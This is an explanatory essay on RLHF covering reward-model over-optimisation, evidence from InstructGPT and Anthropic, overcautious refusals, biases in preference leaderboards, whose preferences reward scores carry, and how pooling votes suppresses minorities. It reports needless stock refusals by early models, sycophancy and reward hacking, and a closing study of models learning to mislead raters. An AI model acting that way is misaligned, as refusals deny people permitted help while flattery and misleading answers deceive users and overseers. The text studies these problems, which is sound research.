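A policy can raise its score by writing better replies or by writing replies that the reward model overrates. Training reinforces both equally. If training goes on long enough, the score keeps rising while real quality stalls or falls, which is called over-optimisation.

Measuring real quality throughout training would take a huge number of human comparisons, so *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) replaced the humans with a model. It treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This "gold" model judged 100,000 pairs of replies, and the researchers trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of its choices. They then optimised a policy against each proxy and recorded both scores. The proxy score kept climbing, while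 the gold score rose and then fell.

They tried two kinds of optimisation, reinforcement learning and best-of-n sampling, with the proxy picking from n replies. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, and a and b for fitted constants, the gain in gold score was close to

best-of-n: d · (a − b · d)

reinforcement learning: d · (a − b · log d)

The first term describes the gains and the second how fast they erode. The formulas also show when to stop. With best-of-n, quality peaks at half the distance at which the gain falls back to zero. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at 37% of the corresponding distance and then declines more slowly. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it held when they tested it up to n = 60,000.

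Larger proxies had a smaller b, so the gold score peaked higher and further from the starting policy. Training the proxies on more comparisons also helped, but those trained on fewer than about 2,000 barely beat chance. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than one with 1.2 billion because it began with better replies, but the gold score peaked at almost the same divergence for both. Adding a KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping training earlier. It did not improve the gold score at any given divergence, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on their settings.

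Two main reasons have been suggested for why quality rises and then falls as the score increases. The first is noise. A very high score usually reflects both real quality and lucky error. If the errors vary as much as the quality does, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings half a point of quality on average. Such noise slows the gains but cannot reverse them. The second reason is extrapolation, which probably causes the fall. If longer answers were always better in the training data, the reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping.

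Bai and colleagues had already seen part of this pattern with reward models trained on human choices. During training, the score rose roughly in a straight line with the square root of the KL divergence. This is expected near the starting point, because a small change in the policy raises the score in proportion to its size and the divergence in proportion to the square of its size. If the scores of the reference model's replies follow a bell curve with standard deviation s, the exact solution gives the same relation, and the average score rises by s · √(2 · KL). Bai and colleagues speculated that as long as the line stays straight, training may only be selecting among things the model could already do.

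The straight line describes the reward model's score, which can be wrong. To check it, the researchers split their comparisons in half, trained a separate reward model on each half, and trained policies against only one of them. The two models' scores agreed at first, but then the model left out of policy training began to give lower scores. The scores stayed closer together when the reward models were larger. When raters compared policies from different points in training, the later ones had improved, but not in line with their scores.

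One remedy is to train the reward model on new comparisons of replies from the current policy. Bai and colleagues tested this with two equal data sets of about 44,000 comparisons each. One contained only replies from early models, and the other also included replies from newer ones. Raters clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixed data. However, each round of comparisons is harder to judge than the last. The final reward model predicted 74% of choices between early replies, but 67% of those between replies from the newest policies.

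DPO also over-optimises, even though it has no separate reward model to exploit. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) used GPT-4's judgments to measure quality and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fitted DPO and similar methods well. Smaller models, and models kept closer to the reference, relied more on simple features such as length. Correcting for length did not prevent over-optimisation and may have made it worse.

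The newest work concerns how far a developer can safely push with a given amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had not been able to describe cleanly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, argue that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

√(min(log M, K))

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. The reasoning is that M comparisons involve at most 2M different replies, so the data cannot identify anything better than the best of those. If quality follows a bell curve, the best of many random draws improves only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Allowing more divergence than log M supports brings no further gain and risks over-optimisation.

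Aouad and colleagues tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The predicted curve fitted the peak gold scores closely, even when random noise had changed a third of the gold model's choices. For the smallest proxy, a plain logarithm fitted almost as well. With either curve, the returns from more comparisons diminish steeply. Over this 500-fold increase in comparisons, √(log M) grows by only about 40%. The researchers selected and reweighted replies from a fixed model instead of training a policy, so they have yet to show that the law holds for full RLHF.

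In both sets of experiments, the gold model's choices are correct by definition, but human raters can all make the same mistake. If raters favour sycophancy, telling users what they want to hear at the expense of accuracy, a larger reward model or more comparisons would only train the policy to flatter more reliably.

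## Why the method works well for conversation

Errors that raters share limit the method in any setting, but raters are unusually well placed to judge conversation. Bai and colleagues chose conversation partly for this reason. They expected human feedback to have its largest advantage over other techniques where people have complex intuitions that are "easy to elicit but difficult to formalize and automate", and looked for tasks that would feel familiar to raters.

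The rater sees a chatbot's whole output, which is the same text the reward model will score, and can judge its tone, clarity and relevance without looking anything up. Facts are harder to judge this way. Bai and colleagues told their raters that lying isn't helpful, yet the raters often preferred replies with links that did not work.

An episode is also just one reply, so the algorithm does not have to work out which of many earlier decisions led to the reward. Longer conversations can also be judged one reply at a time. Bai and colleagues' raters chose between two replies at every turn, so a typical conversation produced about four comparisons. The reward models were slightly more accurate on the first turn and about equally accurate on all later turns.

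A rater can read two short replies and pick one in a few minutes at most, so developers can collect ratings in bulk and keep collecting them as the policy changes. The Anthropic project gathered about 162,000 comparisons.

Most bad replies do little damage. During training, the policy can write thousands of clumsy or offensive replies that nobody outside the project sees, and after release, a user can ignore a poor answer or ask again. Raters have trouble identifying the harmful exceptions because the harm depends on what someone later does with the text. Ouyang and colleagues at first asked raters to mark potentially harmful outputs, but dropped the question because it required too much guessing about how people would use them.

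For many requests, such as a birthday poem, pleasing the reader is part of the task. A tax calculation, by contrast, can be wrong even if the client likes it. Most of the prompts that customers sent to OpenAI were more like the request for a poem. About 57% asked for open-ended writing or brainstorming, and only about 18% for classification or question answering.

### Recognising a good answer

People can often recognise a good answer that they could not have written. Training on demonstrations steers the model towards what raters can write, while training on comparisons only requires raters to tell better answers from worse ones. If a model writes sixteen condolence letters and a rater picks the best, that letter may well be better than one the rater would have written. Reinforcement learning then makes the model more likely to produce the kind of answer raters prefer.

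Bai and colleagues hired professional writers to compose conversations with an ideal assistant, then compared their model's replies with the writers' versions. Raters preferred the model's replies about 57% of the time. The researchers warn that this result may not hold for real-world tasks, and nobody in the test was trying to make the model fail.

Stating rules for a good answer is harder still. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) tested general criteria, written by people, on pairs of research reports. The criteria predicted which report people preferred little better than chance, probably because the qualities that matter change from one request to the next.

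Recognizing a good response is easier than writing one only when the reader can see how good it is. Most people can tell that a letter is tactful, but checking a drug dose takes much of the knowledge needed to prescribe it.

### The evidence from 2022

InstructGPT and Anthropic's assistant provided the early evidence that RLHF works for general conversation. Today's chatbots are far more capable than either, but the early experiments compared models with and without RLHF in unusual detail.

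Ouyang and colleagues selected their raters with a screening test, trained them and answered their questions in a shared chat room. For the main evaluation, raters compared outputs on prompts from customers whose data the team had kept out of training. The table shows how often the raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to other versions of GPT-3.

| Compared with | Preferred InstructGPT |
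|---|---|
| Plain GPT-3 | 85% |
| GPT-3 with worked examples in its prompt | 71% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned only on the raters' demonstrations | 73% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on FLAN, a collection of academic language tasks | 78% |
| GPT-3 fine-tuned on T0, a similar collection | 79% |

The comparison with the demonstration-only model is the most informative because it isolates what preference training added. Raters also preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. Reinforcement learning for the largest InstructGPT took less than 2% of the computation used to pretrain GPT-3.

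The prompts gave InstructGPT an advantage because customers had written them for its earlier versions. Ouyang and colleagues therefore repeated the test with prompts that customers had sent to GPT-3, and the results barely changed.

Other measures improved less evenly. When answers had to come from a supplied text, InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues say that InstructGPT gave truthful and informative answers on TruthfulQA about twice as often as GPT-3, but elsewhere they call the improvement "small but significant". The 1.3-billion-parameter version did slightly worse on this test than a GPT-3 model of the same size.

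InstructGPT produced about 25% fewer toxic outputs than GPT-3 when the prompt asked for respectful language, and about as many without that instruction. The model trained only on demonstrations was the least toxic in this test, but raters liked its outputs least. InstructGPT did not improve on GPT-3 in tests for social stereotypes.

Mixing pretraining text into training did not recover all the losses on standard benchmarks. InstructGPT scored higher than GPT-3 on HellaSwag, a test of choosing plausible continuations, but lower on two reading-comprehension tests and on translation from French.

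Bai and colleagues collected their comparisons in three batches.

| Source of the replies | Helpfulness comparisons | Harm comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| Initial model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies (usually 16), picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| RLHF models, updated about weekly for five weeks | 22,000 | 0 |

As the test with equal data sets showed, the newer replies made the comparisons more useful.

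The effect of RLHF on other abilities depended on model size. Bai and colleagues averaged accuracy over seven benchmarks of general knowledge, common sense and language. After RLHF, their models with 13 and 52 billion parameters scored higher without worked examples and about the same with them. Smaller models scored lower. One possible reason is that nearly all the human comparisons used in RLHF were between replies from 52-billion-parameter models, which differed from the smaller models' replies.

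OpenAI's losses and Anthropic's gains are mostly on different benchmarks, so they do not contradict each other. Together they suggest that training for conversation has modest, uneven effects on other skills.

### Needless refusals

A chatbot has to help people without helping them do harm, and these aims conflict on sensitive requests. Ouyang and colleagues prioritized helpfulness when training InstructGPT, which followed most instructions even when doing so could cause harm. Bai and colleagues' early models were instead too cautious, giving stock advice to seek therapy.

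The reward scores help explain this caution. The policy's replies to prompts meant to provoke harm scored near the top of the range in the comparison data, while its replies to requests for help scored in the ordinary range. Bai and colleagues concluded that training had pushed harmlessness too far and helpfulness not far enough.

A model could get a high harmlessness score by giving a stock refusal, which only requires detecting that a request is harmful. In another experiment, Bai and colleagues built a detector from the internal activity of a 52-billion-parameter model and gave it ten examples of harmful prompts. When given one harmful and one ordinary prompt, the detector rated the harmful one as more suspicious about 94% of the time.

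Answering a harmful request well is much harder. Bai and colleagues wanted a "hostage negotiator", a model that explains what is wrong with the request and tries to talk the user out of it. A model could not learn this from their data, because raters had picked the more harmful reply in each pair. The researchers recommended asking raters to pick the best reply instead, although in early trials some raters had found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while choosing the least harmful one.

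The conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness affected larger reward models less. When Bai and colleagues gave the harm comparisons ten times as much weight, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4% for a reward model with 13 million parameters, but by only 1.5% for one with 52 billion. The larger model may have been better at telling reasonable requests from harmful ones.

Anthropic developed *Constitutional AI* partly to eliminate these evasive answers. The model first revises its own replies to follow written principles, then trains on its own evaluations of which replies are less harmful. These evaluations replaced the raters whose choices had rewarded blunt refusals, although the principles still had to balance helping with avoiding harm.

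### What people still decide

Constitutional AI still relied on people to write the principles and judge helpfulness. Researchers have since found ways to give models more of the judging. In one, a language model scores replies against a *rubric*, a list of weighted criteria. Good rubrics are hard to write, so two methods published in 2026 use human comparisons to train a model to write them.

*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* trains a model to write a new rubric for each request. The model earns most of its reward when the rubric gives a higher score to the report that people preferred. Rubrics from a model trained with this preference reward scored the preferred report higher in about 65% of pairs, well above the near-chance result for general criteria.

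*Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies a similar idea to emotionally supportive chat. A model weights each kind of support based on the conversation. As before, it gets a reward when its rubric gives a higher score to the reply that people preferred. But a rubric can score the right reply higher for the wrong reasons, so the model gets a further reward for giving the most weight to the kind of support that appears most often in that reply.

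In both methods, people's choices determine which written standards the system learns to use, and a model can then apply those standards to any number of replies. These are research designs, and commercial developers may divide the work differently, but both methods needed human comparisons to check whether a rubric matched what readers wanted.

### When the test is another preference vote

Much of the evidence that RLHF works for chat also comes from human preferences, so faults that raters tend to miss can remain after training and go undetected in testing. Ouyang and colleagues also had InstructGPT judged by raters who had supplied no training data, and these raters preferred it to GPT-3 about as often as the training raters did. But if the new raters also favored confident prose, they would approve the same replies. The drop in made-up information is better evidence, because raters could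 check those answers against the supplied text.

Public leaderboards provide far more votes, from a much wider group of people. The best known is Chatbot Arena (now LMArena). A visitor writes a prompt, reads replies from two anonymous models and votes for one, for a tie or for "both are bad". The site then reveals the models' names and uses the votes to rank models.

Presentation is associated with winning such votes. Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026), in *What Wins a Vote?*, analysed about 127,000 votes from Compar:IA, a similar site run by the French government. They compared replies by length, layout and language, controlling for which model wrote each one. An increase of one standard deviation in bold text was associated with 11% higher odds of winning, and an increase of one standard deviation in variety of vocabulary with 17% higher odds. If two replies were otherwise evenly matched,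 the one with that much more bold text would win about 53% of the time.

Small advantages like this add up when a model formats every reply the same way. Adjusting for all the measured features moved 36 of 116 models by at least ten places in the ranking, and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b fell 48 places. But the adjusted ranking was not clearly closer to independent benchmarks of ability. Clear layout and varied vocabulary may help readers or accompany better content, so adjusting for them can remove real quality along with bias.

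Voters' standards also change. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024, all on pairs of models that did not change during that period. Voters rejected both replies 17.1% of the time on average, and for a given pair this share rose by 1.71 percentage points a month. Individual voters, identified by network address, became harsher over time, and those who joined later were harsher from their first recorded vote. Changes in the prompts or the site's interface did not explain the rise. Voters had probably come to expect more as better models appeared.

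Raters' choices between the two replies were much steadier than their grades. In 2024, the stronger model in each pair kept winning about the same share of the votes that named a winner. Developers can therefore combine choices from different months more safely than grades, which is a good reason to train reward models on comparisons. But a comparison doesn't record whether either reply was acceptable, so when a rater has to choose between two bad replies, the reward model learns only which was less bad.

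Developers can also train models specifically to win votes. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) raised the share of Chatbot Arena data in a model's training mix from 0 to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from the same kind of prompts, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Some of this gain may be real improvement at what people ask for, but ArenaHard cannot separate that from adaptation to the tastes of one site's visitors. The researchers regard the result as evidence of overfitting, and disclose that some of them had submitted their own models to the leaderboard.

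Singh and colleagues also found that a few companies could test many versions privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 before it released Llama 4. The best of 27 noisy scores usually overstates how good that version is. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings* (2025) reports that removing 0.003% of the votes can change the order near the top of a leaderboard.

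None of this undermines the finding that people prefer models trained with RLHF, since votes measure preference directly. But votes are weaker evidence that a model's replies are correct. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) reviews earlier studies and concludes that preference votes favour replies that *seem* helpful and only weakly constrain accuracy, honesty and safety. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes the French site, presents its ranking as a measure of users' relative preferences, not of performance on particular tasks.

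*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) goes further, arguing that leaderboards measure how persuasive replies are to typical users, not how well models perform in long, consequential tasks. "Persuasive" is too strong a word for the effects of layout and vocabulary, because that evidence cannot show that voters were misled. But most votes do come from short exchanges. In Zilinskas and colleagues' full set of 137,293 French votes, about 11% came after the user had written more than one message.

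## Whose preferences the reward score carries

A reward model learns to predict the choices of human raters. The developer picks the prompts, hires the raters, writes their instructions, combines their votes and decides which trained model to release, and each of these decisions affects whose preferences end up in the score.

Ouyang and colleagues described InstructGPT's raters in detail and discussed whose preferences the model had learned. Customers wrote about 80% of the prompts for the reward model, and raters wrote the rest. OpenAI had admitted most customers from a waiting list that started with its own employees, so people connected to the company were overrepresented. The customer also isn't always the person who reads the output. A company might want a model that keeps users on its platform as long as possible, which the users may not want.

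The researchers hired the raters through Upwork, a site for freelancers, and Scale AI, a company that supplies labelled data. Candidates took a four-part screening test. The researchers measured how often each candidate agreed with them about which texts were sensitive and how often the candidate ranked outputs as they did. They also graded answers to delicate prompts and asked candidates which topics and cultural groups they felt able to judge sensitive speech about. The last question partly substituted for hiring a demographically mixed team, which the researchers say they could not legally do.

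A candidate whose tastes differed from the researchers' was therefore less likely to be hired. The test may have mattered less than this suggests, since raters from outside the training team had not taken it and still liked InstructGPT about as much as raters on the team did.

The researchers' preferences also entered through the written instructions. These prioritized helpfulness during training but truthfulness and harmlessness in the final evaluations, so a reply that was helpful but untruthful or harmful could win in training and lose in evaluation. The evaluation instructions also covered smaller matters, such as not assuming that "football" means American football. For borderline cases, raters were told to ask themselves which output they would rather receive from a customer assistant.

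Of the 19 raters who answered a satisfaction survey, 17 agreed that the pay was fair and two were neutral. But to keep costs down, most comparisons were judged by only one rater each, so the data rarely show where a second rater would have disagreed.

The same 19 people answered questions about themselves. About half were Southeast Asian and about a third were white. The most common nationalities were Filipino and Bangladeshi (22% each) and American (17%). About three quarters were under 35, nobody was 65 or older, and 89% had a degree. Ouyang and colleagues say the group does not represent everyone who will use or be affected by the model. They claim only to have matched one group's preferences for one application, and they consider it impossible to match everyone's preferences at once.

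For many prompts, it may not matter much whose preferences the reward score carries. Only 7.7% of the reward model's training prompts asked for opinionated content, and 1.1% for a moral judgement. A 28-year-old Filipino graduate and a 70-year-old American widow may well agree on which summary of an article is clearer, though they are less likely to agree about religion.

### Comparing models with opinion polls

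Researchers can look for such differences by giving a language model questions that the public has also answered. In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?*, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) took 1,498 multiple-choice questions from polls by the Pew Research Center, a US polling organisation. They recorded the probability that each of nine models assigned to each answer and compared these probabilities with the answers of 60 demographic groups.

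Their score is 1 when a model spreads its answers exactly as a group does, and it drops more the further apart their answers are. Suppose a question has four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone in a group picks the first. A model that always picks the second scores 0.67, and a model that always picks the last scores 0. The table shows average scores for two pretrained models and for later models, tuned with human feedback, from the same companies.

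| Group of Americans | OpenAI, pretrained (davinci) | OpenAI, tuned (text-davinci-003) | AI21 Labs, pretrained (j1-grande) | AI21 Labs, tuned (j1-grande-v2-beta) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.805 | 0.778 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.810 | 0.804 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.786 | 0.788 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.825 | 0.813 |
| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.794 | 0.790 |

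OpenAI's pretrained model matched the views of poorer people better than those of richer people, and its tuned model did the reverse. The tuned model also matched liberals best. Tuning lowered the model's match with richer people and liberals too, but by less than with other groups.

All the scores fell, partly because the tuned model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer. For instance, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than his rating among actual Democrats. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common answer among liberals and moderates, without the range of views within each group. Preference training causes the same loss of variety in jokes and stories.

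The polls do not show what the raters believed. All nine models matched people over 65 poorly, and none of the raters who answered OpenAI's survey was that old, which suggests a link. But Santurkar and colleagues warn against inferring the raters' opinions from the results, because OpenAI had not published the data or the workforce behind its commercial models. They also compared released models that differed in several ways, rather than one model before and after RLHF. AI21's tuned model still matched poorer people best, so human feedback does not always produce the pattern seen in OpenAI's models. Some of the leanings may come from pretraining, which Christian and colleagues found has lasting effects on reward models.

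The models in this study are long out of date, and a multiple-choice answer may differ from what a chatbot would write in conversation. *Reward Model Perspectives* (2025) applied the same polls to reward models, which avoids some of the difficulty of prompting a chatbot for its opinion. It also tested the reward models for social stereotypes and found that they favour different ones, so a developer who uses someone else's reward model may adopt its stereotypes too.

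### What happens when other people do the rating

Polls can show that a model's answers resemble some groups' views more than others', but not whether different raters would have changed those answers. To find that out, researchers need ratings linked to the people who gave them. For *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and paid them £9 an hour for a task that took 70 minutes on average. The participants held 8,011 conversations with 21 language models. To open each conversation, a participant wrote a prompt, saw up to four replies from different models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The researchers gave participants no guidelines about what made a reply good. They told the models to keep replies to 50 words, partly to avoid tiring participants, so the ratings provide little evidence about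 long answers.

Who took part affected the prompts as well as the ratings. Participants in the United States asked about abortion more often than those from any other region, and older people asked more about elections and travel than younger people. Participants' preferences differed even when they asked the same question. Seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked some version of whether God exists, and they disagreed about which replies were good.

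The choice of raters also changed which model ranked highest. Llama-7b, a small model from Meta, fell seven places when only participants in Asia counted, and Mistral-7b, from the French company Mistral, rose seven places among participants in Africa. Chance had a large effect too. When Kirk and colleagues repeatedly drew 100 participants at random, the model each group collectively preferred varied fairly evenly among the top ten.

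The researchers then simulated a developer's decision about which model to release. They drew groups of people from the US sample, used each group's average ratings to select one model, and calculated how well that model suited everyone else. Smaller groups were more likely to select a model that people liked less. All-male groups tended to make worse choices for the population than mixed groups of the same size. All-white groups of 100 chose slightly better models for the population as a whole than representative groups of 100 did, but worse models for people who were not white.

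No choice of raters would have satisfied everyone. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice among the four shown only 45% of the time. The participants were English-speaking crowdworkers and disproportionately white, Western and educated, so tastes probably vary more among all users.

### How pooling removes disagreement

Once the ratings are in, most developers combine them in a single reward model. Suppose 60% of raters mildly prefer reply A and 40% strongly prefer reply B. The best-fitting score gap depends only on how the votes split, so it is

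ln(0.6 / 0.4) ≈ 0.41

in favour of A. If each person in the majority gains 1 point of satisfaction from getting A, and each person in the minority gains 5 from getting B, then always giving A yields 0.6 points per person and always giving B yields 2. The score still favours A.

At this stage the minority is still visible, since a gap of 0.41 predicts that 40% of choices will go to B. It disappears during reinforcement learning. If the reference model writes A and B equally often, the ideal policy gives A odds of

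(0.6 / 0.4)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the KL penalty. With β = 1, A gets 60% and the policy mirrors the vote. With β = 0.1, the odds are about 58 to 1 and A gets about 98%. A modest majority among raters has become near-uniformity in the output.

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, give an example where this would do harm. A company uses students' feedback to train a chatbot that advises high-school students on applying to college. Most of its customers come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US programme that helps low-income students pay for college. The chatbot learns to leave it out to spare most students a little reading, even though others could miss their chance to go to college as a result. If 80% of students vote against mentioning the grant and 20% vote for it, the ideal policy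 with β = 0.1 mentions it about once in a million replies.

The student's income is an example of what Siththaranjan and colleagues call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects a rater's choice but isn't given to the reward model as input. Other examples are the rater's identity and the criterion the rater applied, as when a developer mixes comparisons about helpfulness with comparisons about harm.

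They prove that with hidden context, the reward model ranks replies by their *Borda count*, a measure from voting theory. In their version, a reply's Borda count is how often it wins, on average, against the other replies. The proof assumes unlimited data, a reward model flexible enough to give each reply any score, and raters who compare every pair equally often.

With only two replies, the Borda count follows the majority, but with three it can favor a reply that the majority ranks second. For example, B scores highest if the 60% rank the replies A, B, C and the 40% rank them B, C, A.

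| | Against A | Against B | Against C | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A wins | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B wins | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| C wins | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

Reply A wins a majority against each of the other two, but B has the highest average win rate. Fitting the Bradley-Terry formula to these percentages gives B a reward score about 0.31 higher than A's. If the reference model writes all three replies equally often and β = 0.1, the ideal policy gives B about 95% of the time. Without C, it gave A 98% of the time, so adding C changes the most frequent reply from A to B, even though nobody ranks C first.

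*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) considers a method to have failed if it passes over an option that beats every other head-to-head. Here B is arguably a sensible compromise, since nobody ranks it last. The more serious problem is that the winner depends on whether C is included, and therefore on which outputs the developer happened to show the raters.

Raters can exploit this. If the majority pretended to prefer C to B, B would win only 40% of its comparisons with C, its average would drop to 40%, and A would come first again. Siththaranjan and colleagues point out that raters who want to influence the model therefore have a reason to misreport their preferences. Paid contractors with one comparison each have little motive to do so, but an organised group of users rating a public chatbot might have one.

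These results from voting theory apply only roughly to language models. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* cites Dai and Fleisig's caution that an election has a fixed list of candidates, while a language model can write an enormous number of related replies and changes as the data come in.

### How far average welfare can fall short

Pooling would be less worrying if the reward model ranked replies by their average benefit to people. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that it often does when people's differences resemble random noise of the same size for every reply. In general, however, no method can recover the average benefit from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data.

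Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, calculate how much value people can lose this way. They suppose that each reply has a value between 0 and 1 for each person, and measure a training method by its *distortion*. This is the highest average value any permitted policy could achieve, divided by the average value the trained policy achieves, in the worst case. A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people might get half the average value they could have had.

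Each person in this model chooses between replies by a Bradley-Terry formula of their own, and a number k sets how reliably they choose what they value more. With k = 5, someone who values one reply at 1 and another at 0 picks the better one 99% of the time. If each person makes only one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(k / 2) · (1 + e^(−k)) / (1 − e^(−k))

which is about 2.5 for k = 5.

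The proof relies on a small minority with strong feelings. Suppose about 5% of people value reply A at 1 and every other reply at 0, while the remaining 95% value A at 0 and every other reply at 0.02. With k = 5, the minority almost always picks A and the majority picks it slightly less than half the time, so A wins half of its comparisons overall, as does every other reply. The data therefore don't show that A has the higher average value, 0.048 compared with 0.019 for each of the others. This happens because a person's vote hardly changes once their preference is strong, so people who care fifty times as much have far less than fifty times the influence.

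RLHF can do worse than this unavoidable minimum. With no limit on how far the policy may move from the reference model, RLHF's distortion for k = 5 is above 2.5 and at most about 6.4. With such a limit, the distortion can grow exponentially with k. Gölz and colleagues' example of exponential growth depends on raters comparing a very different mix of replies from the one the reference model produces. They leave open whether distortion can grow exponentially when the two mixes match. InstructGPT's raters mostly compared replies from models trained on demonstrations, much like its reference model, so the exponential result may not apply to it. These numbers are all worst cases, and nobody has measured the distortion of a commercial chatbot.

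An alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, does reach the minimum. It drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other permitted policy would beat in a vote. This improves the guarantee for the average person but does not protect minorities. In the 60/40 example, with no limit on how far the policy may move, the resulting policy gives A every time.

### Remedies and their costs

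The most direct remedy is to recruit a representative panel. This need not be expensive, since paying all 1,500 participants at PRISM's hourly rate would come to about £16,000. It is harder to supervise so many people closely. Ouyang and colleagues kept their team small so they could stay in constant contact with raters who worked full-time. A representative panel also changes only who votes, so if the developer pools the votes in the usual way, 98% of the replies still match the preference of a 60% majority. Ouyang and colleagues suggest giving more weight to raters from a minority group when a text particularly affects that group, but then the developer has to decide which texts those are and how much weight is fair.

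Developers can also make disagreement between raters visible. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models that give each reply a range of scores instead of one number, with a wider range where raters' choices conflict. They tested these models on Anthropic's comparisons and on jailbreaks, prompts that trick a model into a harmful reply. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful reply above the safe one for 25% of the jailbreaks. The figure was 13% for one of the new models when it was scored by the pessimistic end of its range, and its accuracy on helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the ordinary model. But with a pessimistic score, anyone who objects has something close to a veto. That suits dangerous requests better than jokes, because it would favour jokes that offend nobody.

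Another option is to give different groups different replies. In *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) train one policy that adjusts to the groups each user belongs to. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person for training. Under Nash learning, the worst-served group would have been 28% better off with the single mix of coffees that suited it best. Under the new method, the figure was 8%.

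Choosing between four coffees is much simpler than training a chatbot. The method also requires the developer to define the groups in advance and know who belongs to them, both in training and in use. The precision for each group depends on how many of its members supplied comparisons, so serving a group that makes up 1% of users as precisely as the whole population takes about a hundred times as much data. The gain also depends on how similar preferences are within each group. If group membership doesn't help predict a person's preferences, the method can guarantee no more than Nash learning does.

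Full personalisation would fit the model to each user rather than to a group. The simplest way to do this is to describe the user in the prompt. When Santurkar and colleagues told models to answer as a member of one of 22 groups, most models moved somewhat closer to that group's opinions, but they still matched some groups better than others. Those were early models, and newer ones may do better. Even if personalisation worked, a chatbot that reflects each user's opinions could deepen polarisation, and it would need a lot of information about its users. Common rules would still be necessary, because a reply that suits the person who asked for it can still harm someone else.

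Those rules could come from the public. Anthropic tried this in 2023 with *Collective Constitutional AI*, which used public input to write the principles for a model. In PRISM, Kirk and colleagues asked participants to rate the importance of various qualities in an AI out of 100, which gives some idea of what people would agree on. Factual accuracy, fluency and helpfulness averaged between 86 and 89. Reflecting the participant's own values averaged 54, and opinions varied widely. People could therefore agree fairly easily that a chatbot should be accurate, but much less easily on what it should do when values conflict. The qualities that participants rated as important were also only weakly related to their reasons for choosing particular replies, so rules that people endorse may produce replies they don't like.

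### Whether preferences are the right target

All of these remedies try to measure or combine preferences better. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024), by Zhi-Xuan and colleagues, raises the deeper objection that preferences are the wrong target.

People can prefer what is bad for them. Kirk and colleagues mention participants who wanted chatbots to seem more human, despite evidence that this can cause harm. People can also prefer what is bad for others, or want incompatible things. Some participants wanted a chatbot that would argue their side of a political dispute, while others wanted it to stay neutral. Averaging these preferences treats them as equally legitimate, which is itself a moral position.

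The philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguishes between what people choose, what they would choose on reflection, what is in their interest, and what they value. He argues for aligning AI with "fair principles" that people with different moral beliefs could endorse after reflection. Ouyang and colleagues, who discuss his work, aimed for what users seemed to intend, which they describe as a simplification.

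The case for preferences is mostly practical. A developer can collect thousands of comparisons, but nobody has a test for what people would endorse after ideal reflection. Principles still require judgement, since someone has to decide whether a particular reply is respectful or fair, and comparisons are a way to ask people other than the developer. A company that overrides users' choices on the grounds that it knows their interests better also needs to justify that power. Preferences at least give users evidence to point to when they think the company is wrong.

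That last argument holds only if outsiders can examine the evidence. PRISM links every rating to an anonymised profile, so anyone can recalculate the rankings with a different set of people and see who would be worse off. For InstructGPT, most comparisons were each judged by a single contractor following OpenAI's instructions, and users had no say in the choice of contractors or the instructions.

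## What raters reward when they cannot check the work

A wider panel of raters, or a fairer way of pooling their votes, helps only if the raters can judge the answers they are comparing. A rater who wants the correct answer but cannot tell which of two answers is correct will pick the one that looks correct. The reward model learns to predict that choice, and training then makes the policy better at producing answers that look correct.

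*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes whether an output is correct, whether a rater approves of it, and how highly the reward model scores it. Over-optimisation opens a gap between the reward model's scores and raters' approval. Fresh comparisons can narrow that gap, because raters notice the bad replies that the reward model overrates. A gap between approval and correctness is harder to close, because raters would have to notice their own mistakes.

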